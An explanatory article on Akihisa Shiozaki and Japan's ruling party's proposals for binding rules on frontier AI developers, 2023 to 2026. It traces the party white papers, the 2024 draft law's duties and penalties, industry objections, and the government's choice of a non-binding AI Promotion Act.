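# Akihisa Shiozaki and the Liberal Democratic Party on frontier AI rules in Japan, 2023 to 2026

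## Who is Akihisa Shiozaki, and what did his party's 2023 AI white paper propose?

Akihisa Shiozaki, a former lawyer, is a member of the House of Representatives, the lower house of Japan's parliament (the Diet). He belongs to the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has led most Japanese governments since 1955, and helped write its first policy on generative AI. In April 2023 a party team with Shiozaki as its secretary-general asked the government to study binding rules for the most serious risks of AI. In February 2024 experts attached to the same team outlined a law with duties and penalties for developers of the most powerful models. The Diet passed Japan's first law specifically on AI, the AI Promotion Act, in 2025, but it includes no such duties or penalties.

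Few observers in early 2024 would have predicted that outcome. The Republic of Agora (2025) points to two papers from that year, one published by the LDP in February and the other by the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team in May. Both recommended new rules for large foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Japan's allies seemed to be moving in the same direction. The Biden administration had issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the European Union was about to adopt its AI Act. How much of Japan's policy can be attributed to Shiozaki depends partly on which posts he held and when.

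### Career and posts

Shiozaki made his name in corporate crisis management. WebX's *Akihisa Shiozaki*, a speaker biography for a July 2023 technology conference in Tokyo, lists among his clients companies involved in the investigations into rigged benchmark interest rates, a car-parts maker with a global recall, and the former Olympus chief executive who exposed that company's accounting scandal. In 2006 and 2007, he was a senior policy adviser in the Prime Minister's Office during Shinzo Abe's first government. He won Ehime's first district, which covers Matsuyama, in 2021 after his father, Yasuhisa Shiozaki, retired from the seat. He held it in the 2024 and 2026 elections.

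The LDP set up its Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AI (here the LDP AI project team) on 3 February 2023, a little over two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Masaaki Taira chaired it, and Shiozaki was secretary-general, the member who normally runs the agenda, lines up the experts and oversees the drafting. The two men held the same roles on a related team for web3, the party's term for blockchain-based services.

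*Akihisa Shiozaki*, a short profile from the McCain Institute, an American policy institute, describes Shiozaki as the lead author of the 2023 white paper, which fits the job he had. But profiles of this kind usually rely on information from their subjects, and the white paper was published under the team's name, with no individual author on its cover. "Lead author" is probably a fair description of his role, though it doesn't mean that every sentence of the paper is his personal opinion.

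After Prime Minister Fumio Kishida reshuffled his cabinet in September 2023, Shiozaki became one of two parliamentary vice-ministers of health, labour and welfare, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *KISHIDA Fumio*, the official roster of Kishida's governments. This post, in the most junior of the three political ranks in a Japanese ministry, matters more for what came later than his previous one. The appointments date from 15 September, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *First Meeting of Parliamentary Vice-Ministers and Commemorative Photograph Session* (2023). The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *List of Parliamentary Vice-Ministers* (2024), dated 3 October 2024, shows that he still held the post more than a year later, after Shigeru Ishiba had replaced Kishida.

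When the outline with penalties reached the LDP AI project team in February 2024, Shiozaki was in the government with a health portfolio. He had probably given up his party post, since LDP members ordinarily do so when they take government office, but this is an inference from custom. The WebX biography lists him as secretary-general in July 2023, and neither it nor the McCain profile gives the date he stepped down. His leading role in the team is therefore documented for the 2023 white paper but not for the 2024 draft.

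He has since risen one rank to state minister, the tier directly below minister, in Sanae Takaichi's government, according to the Cabinet Office's *List of Ministers, State Ministers and Parliamentary Vice-Ministers*. The list does not include state ministers' portfolios, so it is unclear from the list whether his work there covers AI. The minister for AI strategy is Toshiharu Furukawa.

### How a party paper becomes government policy

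An LDP project team is a group of the party's Diet members who pick a subject, question officials, academics and companies about it, and write proposals. It has no legal powers. The AI team belonged to the party's headquarters for the promotion of a digital society, which comes under the Policy Research Council, the body that decides party policy. Once the council approves a team's paper, it becomes LDP policy, though the government is free to ignore it.

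In practice the government rarely ignores such a paper entirely, because the LDP supplies the prime minister and most of the cabinet. By long custom, the cabinet also clears its bills with the party's policy organs before sending them to the Diet, so a ministry that wants a bill passed has good reason to pay attention to what the relevant party team has asked for.

The team had a full draft of the 2023 white paper by 30 March, eight weeks after the team was set up, and a final summary by 13 April. Taira then announced that the Policy Research Council had approved both the AI paper and its web3 counterpart as party policy. On 9 May the two teams handed their papers to Kishida at his office, according to a party notice that nishio's *AI web3 White Paper* reproduces in machine translation.

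Outsiders easily confuse the party with the government. When the web3 team's paper came out that April, asking for tax reform and clearer accounting standards, CoinDesk's headline was *Japan Approves Web3 White Paper to Promote Industry Growth in the Country* (2023), although the paper was a party document. Everything the AI team wrote, including the 2024 draft law, was also a party document.

### Soft law, hard law and Japan's position from 2019

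Throughout the Japanese debate, "soft law" means guidelines and codes that companies are asked to follow without legal penalty, and "hard law" means legally binding duties backed by orders, fines or criminal penalties. A ministry can revise a guideline in a few months, and a company that finds a provision unworkable can explain why it is not following it. However, a company that does not care about the guideline can also ignore it.

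From 2019, Japan relied on soft law to govern AI specifically. That March, the government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which are based on dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability, according to the Cabinet Office. Ministries then turned the principles into guidance, including the communications ministry's AI Utilization Guidelines of August 2019 and the industry ministry's governance guidelines, which reached version 1.1 in January 2022 (Center for Strategic and International Studies [CSIS], 2025). In a July 2021 report on AI governance, the industry ministry's expert group concluded that binding requirements covering all uses of AI were unnecessary for the time being.

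AI was still subject to Japan's binding statutes for particular sectors and harms, which apply whether or not a computer is involved. Software that diagnoses disease may need approval as a medical device, self-driving cars have to comply with vehicle-safety and traffic law, and anyone who handles personal data has to follow the privacy statute.

The arrangement works fairly well when an AI system has one job, because some ministry already supervises that job. It works badly for foundation models because the same model can draft a contract, tutor a child and help someone write malicious code. Sector regulators are responsible only for particular uses, not for the model itself. ChatGPT made this academic question one that Japanese politicians had to take a position on.

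### The April 2023 white paper

The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー* ("AI White Paper", 2023), subtitled a national strategy for a new era of AI, is mostly about economic growth. It opens with the shock of ChatGPT and the reactions of experts who had appeared before the party's team. One expected effects on nearly all existing white-collar work. Another ranked the moment with the invention of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. The team concluded that foundation models could set off a new round of economic growth, and the draft then turns to how Japan might benefit.

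Of the five chapters listed in the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), a set of summary slides, four are promotional:

- a new national AI strategy
- a stronger domestic base for developing AI, which meant computing power and data above all
- thorough use of AI in public administration
- encouragement and support for its use in business

Regulation comes fifth, under a heading that promises a "new approach".

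The case for regulation starts earlier, though, in the opening chapter, where the team named two dangers of large language models, the kind of foundation model behind ChatGPT. The models mix plausible falsehoods into their answers, and they make it easier to spread sophisticated fake information. The team noted that Europe and the United States were already preparing rules to win public acceptance of the technology, and concluded that it was time to reconsider how far Japan stood from Western regulation. This was a real shift for a ruling party whose government had spent four years on guidelines.

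Building on this, the team argued in the regulation chapter that if Japan adopted a framework wholly unlike those of Europe and the United States, the disadvantages for Japan would soon outweigh the benefits. The team did not deny that a country benefits from having lighter rules than its neighbours, since firms can launch products sooner and foreign developers may choose to work there.

A Japanese company that sells AI services in Europe has to meet European rules whatever Tokyo decides, so it gains little from lax rules at home, and foreign customers may distrust its products if Japan has no comparable safeguards. A government with no rules of its own also has less influence when others negotiate common standards. But this is a reason to keep Japan's rules close to its partners' rules, so it supports strict rules only while theirs are strict. In April 2023 the EU's AI Act was still a bill,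 and the United States had no general AI statute.

The team also warned that hard law alone cannot keep pace with the technology. A statute takes a year or more to prepare and pass, and a rule written for current models may not describe any on the market a year later. The team therefore wanted to find out where guidelines would not be enough, and did not propose scrapping them.

The white paper named three areas of serious risk: grave violations of human rights, national security, and undue interference in democratic processes. It asked the government to study "laws and regulations" for these areas. This choice makes sense because the damage in each area may be hard to reverse (an election cannot easily be rerun), and the people most likely to cause it are the least likely to respect a voluntary code.

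The team asked for a study. It proposed no legal duties, no threshold for deciding which models a law should cover, no regulator, no reporting requirement and no fine. The three areas are kinds of harm, not kinds of company, so a law built on them might have applied to those who misuse AI as much as to those who develop it. The proposal to place legal duties specifically on developers of frontier AI models, the most capable foundation models of their time, came only in the draft of February 2024. The white paper did, however, make hard law an acceptable subject of discussion inside the governing party.

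The team had wanted a new strategy and a central body to direct it. Within weeks the government set up such a body, but it left the question of binding rules for later. The Cabinet Office established an AI Strategy Council in May 2023, which soon produced a "Tentative Summary of AI Issues" that dealt mainly with the risks of generative AI. Its immediate aim, according to CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, was nonetheless to promote voluntary efforts by business. In June the council told the communications and industry ministries to merge their existing guidelines and update them for generative AI.

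The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), the follow-up published the next April, called the 2023 paper the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI. The same team wrote both papers, and Japan had published two national AI strategies before ChatGPT existed. Still, the description is roughly right for generative AI policy.

### What Shiozaki said about it in 2023

Shiozaki spent that summer explaining the policy to technology audiences. There is little record of these talks, but what exists is consistent. At WebX on 25 July he had a twenty-minute slot on how nations can keep up with new technology. The organisers billed him as someone who knew that Japan had to master both web3 and AI to be the world's leading innovator. The wording is theirs, but it indicates that the audience expected him to talk about innovation rather than penalties.

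At another event, the New Context Conference in Tokyo, Shiozaki outlined the party's AI proposals and said of a "Japanese ChatGPT" that Japan would no longer build the Battleship Yamato. The wording is approximate because it comes from a CNET Japan headline, which nishio's *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore* gives in machine-translated English. The Yamato was one of the two largest battleships ever built. Japan commissioned it in December 1941, just as aircraft were making such ships obsolete, and American planes sank it in 1945. In Japan its name has become shorthand for a huge prestige project that arrives too late. Shiozaki probably meant that the state should not spend heavily on one giant national model to match OpenAI's.

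That view about industrial policy leaves the question of regulation open, but it affects which developers a Japanese frontier law might bind. If Japan was not going to build the biggest models itself, most of those developers would be foreign companies, chiefly American ones.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

At the same conference, Shiozaki also described the Hiroshima AI Process, the international side of Japan's AI policy in 2023. Japan led the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, that year, and the G7 leaders agreed at their Hiroshima summit in May to start joint work on generative AI. On 30 October they issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models.

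The code has eleven points, many of which resemble statutory requirements. Under it, developers should test for risks before and after release, using methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They should also report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect their models against theft and, where feasible, mark AI-generated content so people can recognise it.

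The McCain Institute credits Shiozaki with a "central role" in the process but does not describe what he did. The phrase may overstate his part in what was a negotiation between governments. He was a party official outside the government when the process began and a vice-minister at the health ministry when the G7 issued the code, and neither post made him a negotiator. He may well have shaped Japan's position through the party in the spring of 2023, and he certainly promoted the process in public.

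The code filled part of the gap that the white paper had identified, since it gave Japan a text addressed directly to the developers of frontier models. The two ministries then wrote their merged AI Guidelines for Business, published in April 2024, to align with the code. Both texts are soft law, so a developer can disregard them without breaking the law.

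## What would the 2024 draft law have required of frontier AI developers?

On 16 February 2024, five outside experts presented the LDP AI project team with the outline of a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI (tentative name)", here called the Responsible AI draft. The law would have let the government designate the developers of the most powerful models, give them seven duties, and fine or prosecute those that broke the rules. The outline had 19 slides, several of them only headings, and contained no statutory text.

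### Authors and status

The title slide of the Liberal Democratic Party presentation names four lawyers (Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada, Hayato Maruta and Masaharu Koyano) and Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University. It describes them as volunteers from the project team's working group. Tonomura is a partner at Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, a Tokyo law firm, and has been a member of the project team since 2023, according to Chambers' *About Keiji Tonomura*. Maruta is an associate at the same firm, and Chambers' *About Hayato Maruta* mentions his experience proposing AI bills to the ruling party. Okada practises at Mori Hamada, and Legal 500 lists him as a member of both the party team and the government's AI Strategy Council.

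Three of the five later advised the government on its own AI law. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), the minutes of a joint meeting that December, lists Okada on the AI Strategy Council and Tonomura and Ikegai on the AI Policy Study Group, which worked alongside it.

The draft is probably best described as a "private proposal", the label used in Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), a law firm's newsletter. It was neither a bill nor a party decision, though news coverage and law firms' summaries often made it sound like one. According to Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, the Nikkei newspaper expected the party to propose a law by the end of the year, with penalties for developers such as OpenAI. DLA Piper (2024), an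 international law firm, told clients in October 2024 that "the government" had disclosed the draft. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Hiroki Habuka, who spoke to the project team on AI governance five days after the presentation, calls the draft a concept paper from the party.

Shiozaki, who was by then at the health ministry, has no documented role in the draft. His name is not on the slides, and the team's record of the meeting lists only the five presenters. He may have helped recruit Tonomura, since he was secretary-general for much of the year in which Tonomura joined the team, but this is a guess. *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models* (Kwaak, 2026) describes Shiozaki as an architect of the party's AI policy, but that phrase is too general to show that he worked on the draft.

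### The case for a statute

The five experts argued that Japan was falling out of step with China, the EU and the United States. China's binding rules for generative AI services had taken effect in August 2023, and the EU's institutions had reached a political agreement on the AI Act that December. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department had proposed a rule that would require cloud companies to report on the training of certain powerful models, with criminal penalties for breaches. The American example was the weakest, because President Biden's executive order bound only federal agencies, as the five acknowledged, and the Commerce rule was still a proposal.

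They then set out two scenarios for a Japan without its own law. In one, a company from a country outside frameworks such as the Hiroshima AI Process offers services in Japan that run on its own frontier model. The Japanese government knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security, so it can hardly assess the risk, which might be serious for economic security.

In the other scenario, a large American company normally volunteers some information to the Japanese government. When something goes wrong, the company deals first with the American and European authorities because they have legal powers over it. Those authorities get the details, while the Japanese government gets a vaguer account later, and the harm in Japan may spread in the meantime.

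The American scenario is the better argument for a Japanese statute, because a company with Japanese customers and a Tokyo office has something to lose if it ignores an order. It would be hard to fine a company with neither, and the draft included no power to keep that company's model off the Japanese market.

### From designation to penalties

Under the draft law, the government would have designated the developers of foundation models "of a certain scale and purpose." Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute understood that the draft was not meant to cover small models or start-ups. An American company that trained a frontier model and sold access to it in Japan, for example, would first have been designated. A Japanese retailer that built a shopping assistant on that model would have had no duties under this part of the law, because it had not developed the model.

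After designation, the company would have to set up the staff and procedures to carry out seven duties. The five modelled these on the voluntary commitments that 15 AI companies made to the White House in July and September 2023. There were eight of those, and the slides match them to the Japanese duties one by one:

| US voluntary commitment | Duty in the Responsible AI draft |
|---|---|
| Red-team models internally and externally for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns | Test AI in especially high-risk areas, both in-house and externally |
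| Share information on safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Share risk information among companies and with the government |
| Invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders, to keep unreleased model weights safe | Invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights |
| Give outsiders an incentive to find and report vulnerabilities | Have third parties detect and report vulnerabilities |
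| Enable users to tell when audio or visual content is AI-generated, for instance by watermarks | Adopt a way of notifying users that generative AI is in use |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | Publish the AI's capabilities and limitations |
| Prioritise research on societal risks | Promote research on the societal risks of AI |
| Develop frontier AI to help address society's greatest challenges | None |

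(Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run a copy.)

The slides don't explain why the draft left out the eighth commitment, on addressing society's greatest challenges. The five may have given that aim to the government because a regulator would struggle to judge whether a company was doing enough. The opening part of their law would have had the government fund research, train specialists, strengthen the newly created Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) and promote the use of AI to solve social problems.

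All seven duties require developers to have a system in place, but not to guarantee a result. If a criminal used the American company's model to write malicious code, the company would not automatically be in breach. Officials would ask whether it had tested for that danger and passed on what it found.

The draft took a co-regulation approach, in which the law sets the duties and industry writes the detailed standards for meeting them. Each company, or an industry association, would have published a standard or code of conduct specifying how much testing is enough, including the size and frequency of red-team exercises. As precedents, the five cited the EU's AI Act, under which private standards bodies turn abstract legal requirements into technical specifications, and Japan's own law on the transparency of digital platforms, which already combined duties for large platforms with government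 monitoring.

Co-regulation keeps much of the speed of guidelines, and the people who write the standards know the technology. But companies could write tests they are sure to pass. The five had not settled how to prevent this. They asked whether consumer groups and others should help write the codes, as happens under the EU's Digital Services Act, and whether private bodies should certify compliance.

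The American company would then report regularly to the government or a third party, such as Japan AISI, on how it was meeting its duties. The government would review the report and publish its assessment, and could consult industry and other interested groups during the review. In some cases it could ask the company to correct a failing. If the company neglected its duties or an incident occurred, officials could demand further information and inspect its premises.

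These powers addressed the American scenario. If thieves copied the company's weights, the Japanese government could require the company to explain the theft, rather than rely on its goodwill. However, the draft set no deadline for reporting an incident, so the company could still brief the US government first.

The process would have ended in administrative fines and criminal penalties, while private certifiers could suspend or withdraw their approval. The Liberal Democratic Party slides are inconsistent about what would trigger the state's penalties. The slide on penalties covers breaches of orders and of the duty to report, whereas the one-page summary covers breaches of orders and of duties in general. Under the narrower wording, a company that truthfully reported doing very little testing would face no penalty until it defied an order. Under the broader wording, it might be punished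 for the poor testing itself. The slides also leave unclear when a request for correction would become an order.

### What the draft left open

The five marked many points for further discussion, and some of them would have decided how much the law mattered:

- whether it was necessary and acceptable to regulate the developers of foundation models at all
- how to measure scale and purpose, with the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), the training data and general-purpose use as examples
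- whether the government would designate developers on its own initiative, perhaps with powers to investigate them, or wait for them to notify it
- whether to punish a developer that should have notified the government and did not
- whether the law would apply only to models used in services offered in Japan
- whether developers would have to publish their reports
- how large the fines would be, and which breaches would be crimes
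- when the law would take effect

The need for regulation was still on the list because the proposal was at an early stage. How to measure scale was a harder problem. Parameters are easy to count, but a newer, smaller model can outperform an older, larger one, so a fixed parameter threshold would soon have applied to the wrong companies. The government later rejected rules based on model size.

Geographical reach was just as important for the American company. Many Japanese users would use its model only through another firm's product, so a narrow definition of a service offered in Japan might not have covered the model.

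### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act was much broader than the Responsible AI draft. According to a comparison by the five, the EU bans uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks, regulates high-risk uses, and separately sets requirements for models. The Japanese draft contained only the seven duties for designated developers. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute also stressed that, unlike the European rules, the draft did not envisage immediate bans on particular models or services because of their content.

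The slides left the Japanese penalty undecided and listed a European maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. In the EU AI Act as adopted, that maximum applies to prohibited uses of AI. Providers of general-purpose models face up to €15 million or 3%, so the contrast for frontier developers is less stark than the slides suggest. The five expected the European rules to apply within two years of the Act's passage and gave no date for Japan.

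The Japanese and EU approaches were closest in how they treated the most capable models. The EU gave developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" extra duties to assess and reduce risk, and left much of the detail to standards and codes. A company that had prepared for those duties would probably have found the Japanese ones familiar. This similarity served the 2023 white paper's aim of keeping Japan's rules close to those of its partners.

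### The software industry's objections

The fullest public criticism of the draft was a seven-page submission by BSA (2024), a trade association for business software companies. Its member list included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM and Salesforce, but not OpenAI, Google or Meta. BSA had already given the project team its views on AI regulation in May 2023. The submission endorsed the draft's aims and the idea of co-regulation but objected to much of the content. Neither the five experts nor the party seems to have published a reply.

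BSA's main complaint was that the draft regulated models instead of their uses. It urged caution in defining "foundation" or "frontier" models in law, because their capabilities keep changing, and recommended the OECD's definition of an AI system. BSA wanted duties to apply where AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan, housing, medical treatment or insurance. It also considered the draft's phrase "high-risk areas" too broad, since AI that schedules hospital appointments is in the medical field but does little harm if it fails.

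This argument is sound for discrimination and faulty decisions, but weaker for dangers that come with the model itself, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks, because nobody can assign those to one use in advance. Some of BSA's examples of needless regulation, including spam filters and blurred backgrounds in video calls, were very different from anything the five proposed to regulate.

BSA also warned against duplicating existing law and asked that each company's responsibilities match its role. A developer knows what data it trained a model on and where the model tends to fail, while the business deploying it knows how it is using the model with customers. Rules for developers alone might therefore miss the law's goal. This objection has some force because the draft left deployers to existing law and guidelines, but it supports adding duties for deployers more than dropping those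 for developers.

BSA also expected broad reporting requirements to overwhelm the regulator with documents and force companies to reveal confidential information. It was concerned that co-regulation could become a burden if officials used it arbitrarily and disrupted companies' daily work with constant queries. BSA wanted officials to check that their involvement was necessary, explain how each request served the purpose of the law, and keep the answers confidential. It also wanted designated developers to be free to withhold information that might contain trade secrets. The request for confidentiality is easy to accept, but a general right to withhold is harder to justify, because companies could plausibly call much of what a regulator would need after an incident a trade secret, including details of a model's training or security.

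Finally, BSA objected to outside scrutiny. It wanted the law to drop external testing and rely on employees independent of the development team, who could find problems without exposing secrets. It also wanted to remove the duty on third-party vulnerability reports, which it read as hinting at compulsory audits. It argued that such audits were premature because there were no settled standards for auditing AI and no agreed way to choose an auditor.

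BSA was right that audit standards were immature, but it may have misread the duty. Where the slides match the duties to the American commitments, the Japanese text refers to *promoting* detection and reporting by third parties. That sounds more like rewarding outside researchers who find flaws than hiring an auditor. Several BSA members, including Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce, had already promised the White House that they would carry out external testing, but BSA opposed making it compulsory.

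### The white paper of April 2024

BSA's submission is dated 11 April 2024, the same day as the party's second AI white paper, so the white paper was almost certainly not a response to it. In its recommendations, the Liberal Democratic Party team asked the government to create a "minimum necessary" legal framework for AI models with extremely high risks, drawing on the ideas in the Responsible AI draft. An annex reprinted the draft's one-page summary, including the penalties.

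This gave the volunteers' proposal much more political weight. But the team also told the government to examine, in light of developments abroad, which models the law should cover and what it should require, so the seven duties and the fines did not become party policy. The criterion for coverage had also changed. The five experts had started from a model's scale and purpose, while the white paper referred to the size of the risk, which is closer to what people worry about but harder to measure.

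Voluntary guidelines remained the basis of the party's approach. The team repeated its 2023 warning about rules that lag behind the technology, and wanted companies to continuously assess and reduce their own risks. The law would cover the few cases where a model was too dangerous to remain a black box. The team also recommended checking whether existing laws for medicine, finance and self-driving vehicles needed revision. It asked Japan AISI to study third-party certification, which BSA wanted to keep out of the law.

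The white paper aimed to make Japan the "world's most AI-friendly country", meaning the one that best understood AI and where it was easiest to develop and use. The team saw no conflict between this goal and a binding law, reasoning that people and companies adopt a technology more readily when they feel safe with it. But the white paper's wording on the law varied in strength. The opening chapter mentioned a need to *consider* minimal legal rules, the chapter on safety described some legal duties as necessary, and the recommendation called on the government to put a framework in place. The team wanted measures against AI-generated disinformation ready by that summer but set no date for the law on high-risk models.

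## Why did the government drop binding duties for frontier developers?

The government never formally proposed binding duties for frontier developers. In May 2024 its officials were still asking whether Japan needed them, and by 26 December they had a draft report recommending a law without such duties. The officials probably had doubts from the beginning, and events in Japan and the United States that autumn gave them less reason to overcome those doubts.

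### From May 2024 to February 2025

The Cabinet Office's AI Strategy Team, a group of officials from several ministries, produced the May 2024 paper. They had started the research for it in November 2023, after hearing criticism that voluntary rules might not reduce risk enough and that fair competition might require regulation. They sorted AI businesses by role and level of risk, and considered guidelines sufficient for the low-risk ones. For developers of high-impact, high-risk AI, such as large foundation models, they suggested examining whether a law should supplement the guidelines. One reason was that companies further down the supply chain would struggle to deal with a model's risks once it was in wide use.

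If Japan did legislate, the officials favoured co-regulation, much as the Responsible AI draft had. The law would set basic duties on managing risk and providing information, and a specialist body such as Japan AISI would work out the details with industry. They also listed the drawbacks, including compliance costs, a chilling effect on business, and the difficulty of enforcing rules against online companies that ignore them. The officials had only asked whether regulations were needed, although Hiroki Habuka later wrote for CSIS that this paper recommended new regulations for large foundation models.

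The government set up the AI Policy Study Group in July 2024 to consider the question. At the group's first meeting in early August, Prime Minister Kishida said that discussions, "including whether laws will be required or not", had only just started. Japan Up Close's *What Potential New Regulations Mean for Japan's AI Strategy* (2024), which quotes him, treated the talks as a significant shift towards regulation. It also warned that Kishida's coming departure would complicate matters and that Japan might still end up with no regulation.

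The study group heard from 15 witnesses at three meetings between 23 August and 12 September. Nine were companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, but not OpenAI. The group did not meet again until 26 December, by which time the Interim Report had already been drafted. In those 15 weeks Shigeru Ishiba replaced Kishida, the LDP lost its majority in the lower house, and Donald Trump won the American presidential election.

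It is therefore hard to tell who decided to drop the binding duties, or when. Habuka complained of the study group's "closed, non-transparent discussions". The government knew about the alternative, since three people who wrote the Responsible AI draft were among its advisers.

The public could comment from 27 December to 23 January. According to the official summary, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), 1,868 individuals and 38 organisations sent in 4,557 comments. The final report followed on 4 February. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who sat on the study group, writes in Nishimura & Asahi's *AI新法を読み解く* (2025) that the cabinet approved the bill on 28 February and sent it to the Diet.

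The final version set slightly higher expectations for developers than the government's English translation of the draft, *Interim Report (Tentative)*. It suggested that government guidance should cover steps to reduce inappropriate outputs, disclosure of risks, and appropriate transparency about training data, but it included no binding duties for frontier developers.

### The Interim Report's reasoning

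The government's starting point was that existing laws already deal with most of the harm AI can do. *中間とりまとめ* ("Interim Report", 2025), the final report of the AI Strategy Council and AI Policy Study Group, has a table of 14 risks and the main Japanese laws that apply to each. For example, criminal law covers malicious code and fraud, and labour laws cover biased hiring. The study group also cited real cases, including a computer virus written with generative AI and a swindler who used AI to create a fictitious woman.

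For some risks, the table lists little or no relevant law. For the risk that someone becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI and takes their own life, it lists only the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention, which is mostly about public policy and puts no specific duty on chatbot developers. For loss of control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, the entry is "none".

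The cases also concerned people who misused AI. Laws against fraud and malware can punish them afterwards, but do not require developers to test their models beforehand, which was a central aim of the Responsible AI draft. The study group asked the relevant ministries to consider further measures on the use of AI in cyberattacks or in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These dangers had been among the main reasons for regulating frontier models, so a large part of the question remained open.

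The study group also appealed to technological neutrality, the principle that regulation should not force or favour a particular technology to achieve its goal. For example, if a bank discriminates unlawfully between borrowers, the law should apply whether a clerk or an algorithm made the decision. Like BSA's case for regulating uses instead of models, this argument works well for lending and hiring but less well for dangers that come from the model itself.

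The study group acknowledged the weaknesses of soft law but wanted to rely on voluntary efforts first and regulate by law only where those efforts could not be expected to work. Its main concern was that Japanese companies are so careful to obey the law that new rules might make them hold back research and products unnecessarily.

That may well be true of many Japanese companies, but the study group noted that foreign businesses provide much of the generative AI used in Japan. A law for a few frontier developers would have applied mostly to foreign companies. It might still have affected Japanese firms indirectly, for instance if an American developer delayed a launch in Japan, but the study group did not make this argument.

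Where voluntary efforts failed, any new rules were to protect only rights and interests that needed protection, make clear what was allowed, and consider the burden on companies. Rules for businesses in general had to be manageable even for start-ups. The Responsible AI draft, which was aimed at large developers, would have come close to meeting the last condition.

The study group was also sceptical of using model size to decide whom to regulate. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training, to help identify models with systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 order had used 10<sup>26</sup> for its reporting requirement. But some high-performing models no longer depended on scale, so the study group wanted the government to identify other relevant factors by analysing what kind of model causes a risk, which of its properties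 are responsible, and who might be harmed.

This is a sound objection to a fixed size threshold, but not to binding duties. A law could instead cover models that show dangerous capabilities in tests. The May paper had already raised the same doubt about size and concluded that Japan should consider a model's size and its uses together.

The study group did want a law for some purposes. It recommended a central body to direct AI policy, and a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information and investigating serious incidents. This partly addressed the five experts' worry that Japan would be among the last to learn about an incident, although they had wanted penalties for companies that did not comply with such requests. The study group argued that even a law without penalties can influence companies by stating their responsibilities.

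### The case for a new law

In January 2025, before the Interim Report was final, the Cabinet Office explained the planned bill to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills for legal soundness and consistency with other laws. Its briefing paper, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） 内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), is mainly a case for promoting AI. Officials pointed out that Japan was far behind other countries in models developed, private investment and patent applications, and its people and companies used AI less.

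One existing basic law covered research and innovation and another covered the use of digital technology, but neither had provisions on national security. AI moves so quickly from basic research to everyday use that officials wanted a single law, plan and headquarters for the whole process. These are reasonable grounds for a new law, but they have little to do with whether frontier developers should have duties.

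The government treated public anxiety about AI mostly as an obstacle to adoption. The Cabinet Office cited a 2024 poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI were more hopeful than worried about its spread, while about 70% of those who had never used it were more worried. It concluded that the government had to relieve these fears to get more people to use AI.

The Cabinet Office explained only briefly why it relied on non-binding guidelines. It saw no particular problem with them because international norms such as the Hiroshima AI Process do not require governments to make their contents compulsory. That explains why Japan could choose guidelines, but not why they would be enough. Officials allowed for the possibility that they were wrong by including a clause under which the government would consider further legal measures if new risks emerged.

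### Outside explanations and the dates

Habuka has given the fullest outside account, in his February 2025 paper and in a March interview, CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025). He attributes the change to the difficulty of assessing advanced models, the turn against regulation in the United States and Europe, and a divided Diet. He knows the subject well, having written some of the industry ministry papers behind Japan's soft-law approach. But he is not a neutral observer, because he also represents the AI Governance Association, a group of nearly 100 companies that commented on the draft.

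Several of the events he mentions came too late to have shaped the draft:

| Event | Date | Could it have influenced the December draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Draghi report on EU competitiveness | September 2024 | Yes |
| Ishiba becomes prime minister | 1 October 2024 | Yes |
| LDP loses its lower-house majority | 27 October 2024 | Yes |
| Trump wins the US election | 5 November 2024 | Yes |
| *Draft Interim Report* | *26 December 2024* | |
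| Trump repeals Biden's AI order | 20 January 2025 | No |
| "DeepSeek shock" | January 2025 | No |
| EU's "Competitiveness Compass" | Late January 2025 | No |
| *Final Interim Report* | *4 February 2025* | |
| Paris AI Action Summit | February 2025 | No |

Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's order, so Japanese officials had reason to expect the repeal from early November. But it had not happened by December, and the draft describes the order without suggesting that it might be repealed. The final version mentions the repeal and reaches the same conclusions. If American policy mattered, it was probably because Japanese officials expected Washington to stop pressing for such rules.

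Events in Europe explain the decision less well. The AI Act had entered into force in August 2024, and of the events Habuka mentions, only the Draghi report, which raised concerns that regulation was holding back innovation, came before the draft. The calls for simpler rules in the Competitiveness Compass and the enthusiasm for AI's opportunities at the Paris summit came too late to cause the government's choice, though they may have made the government more comfortable with it.

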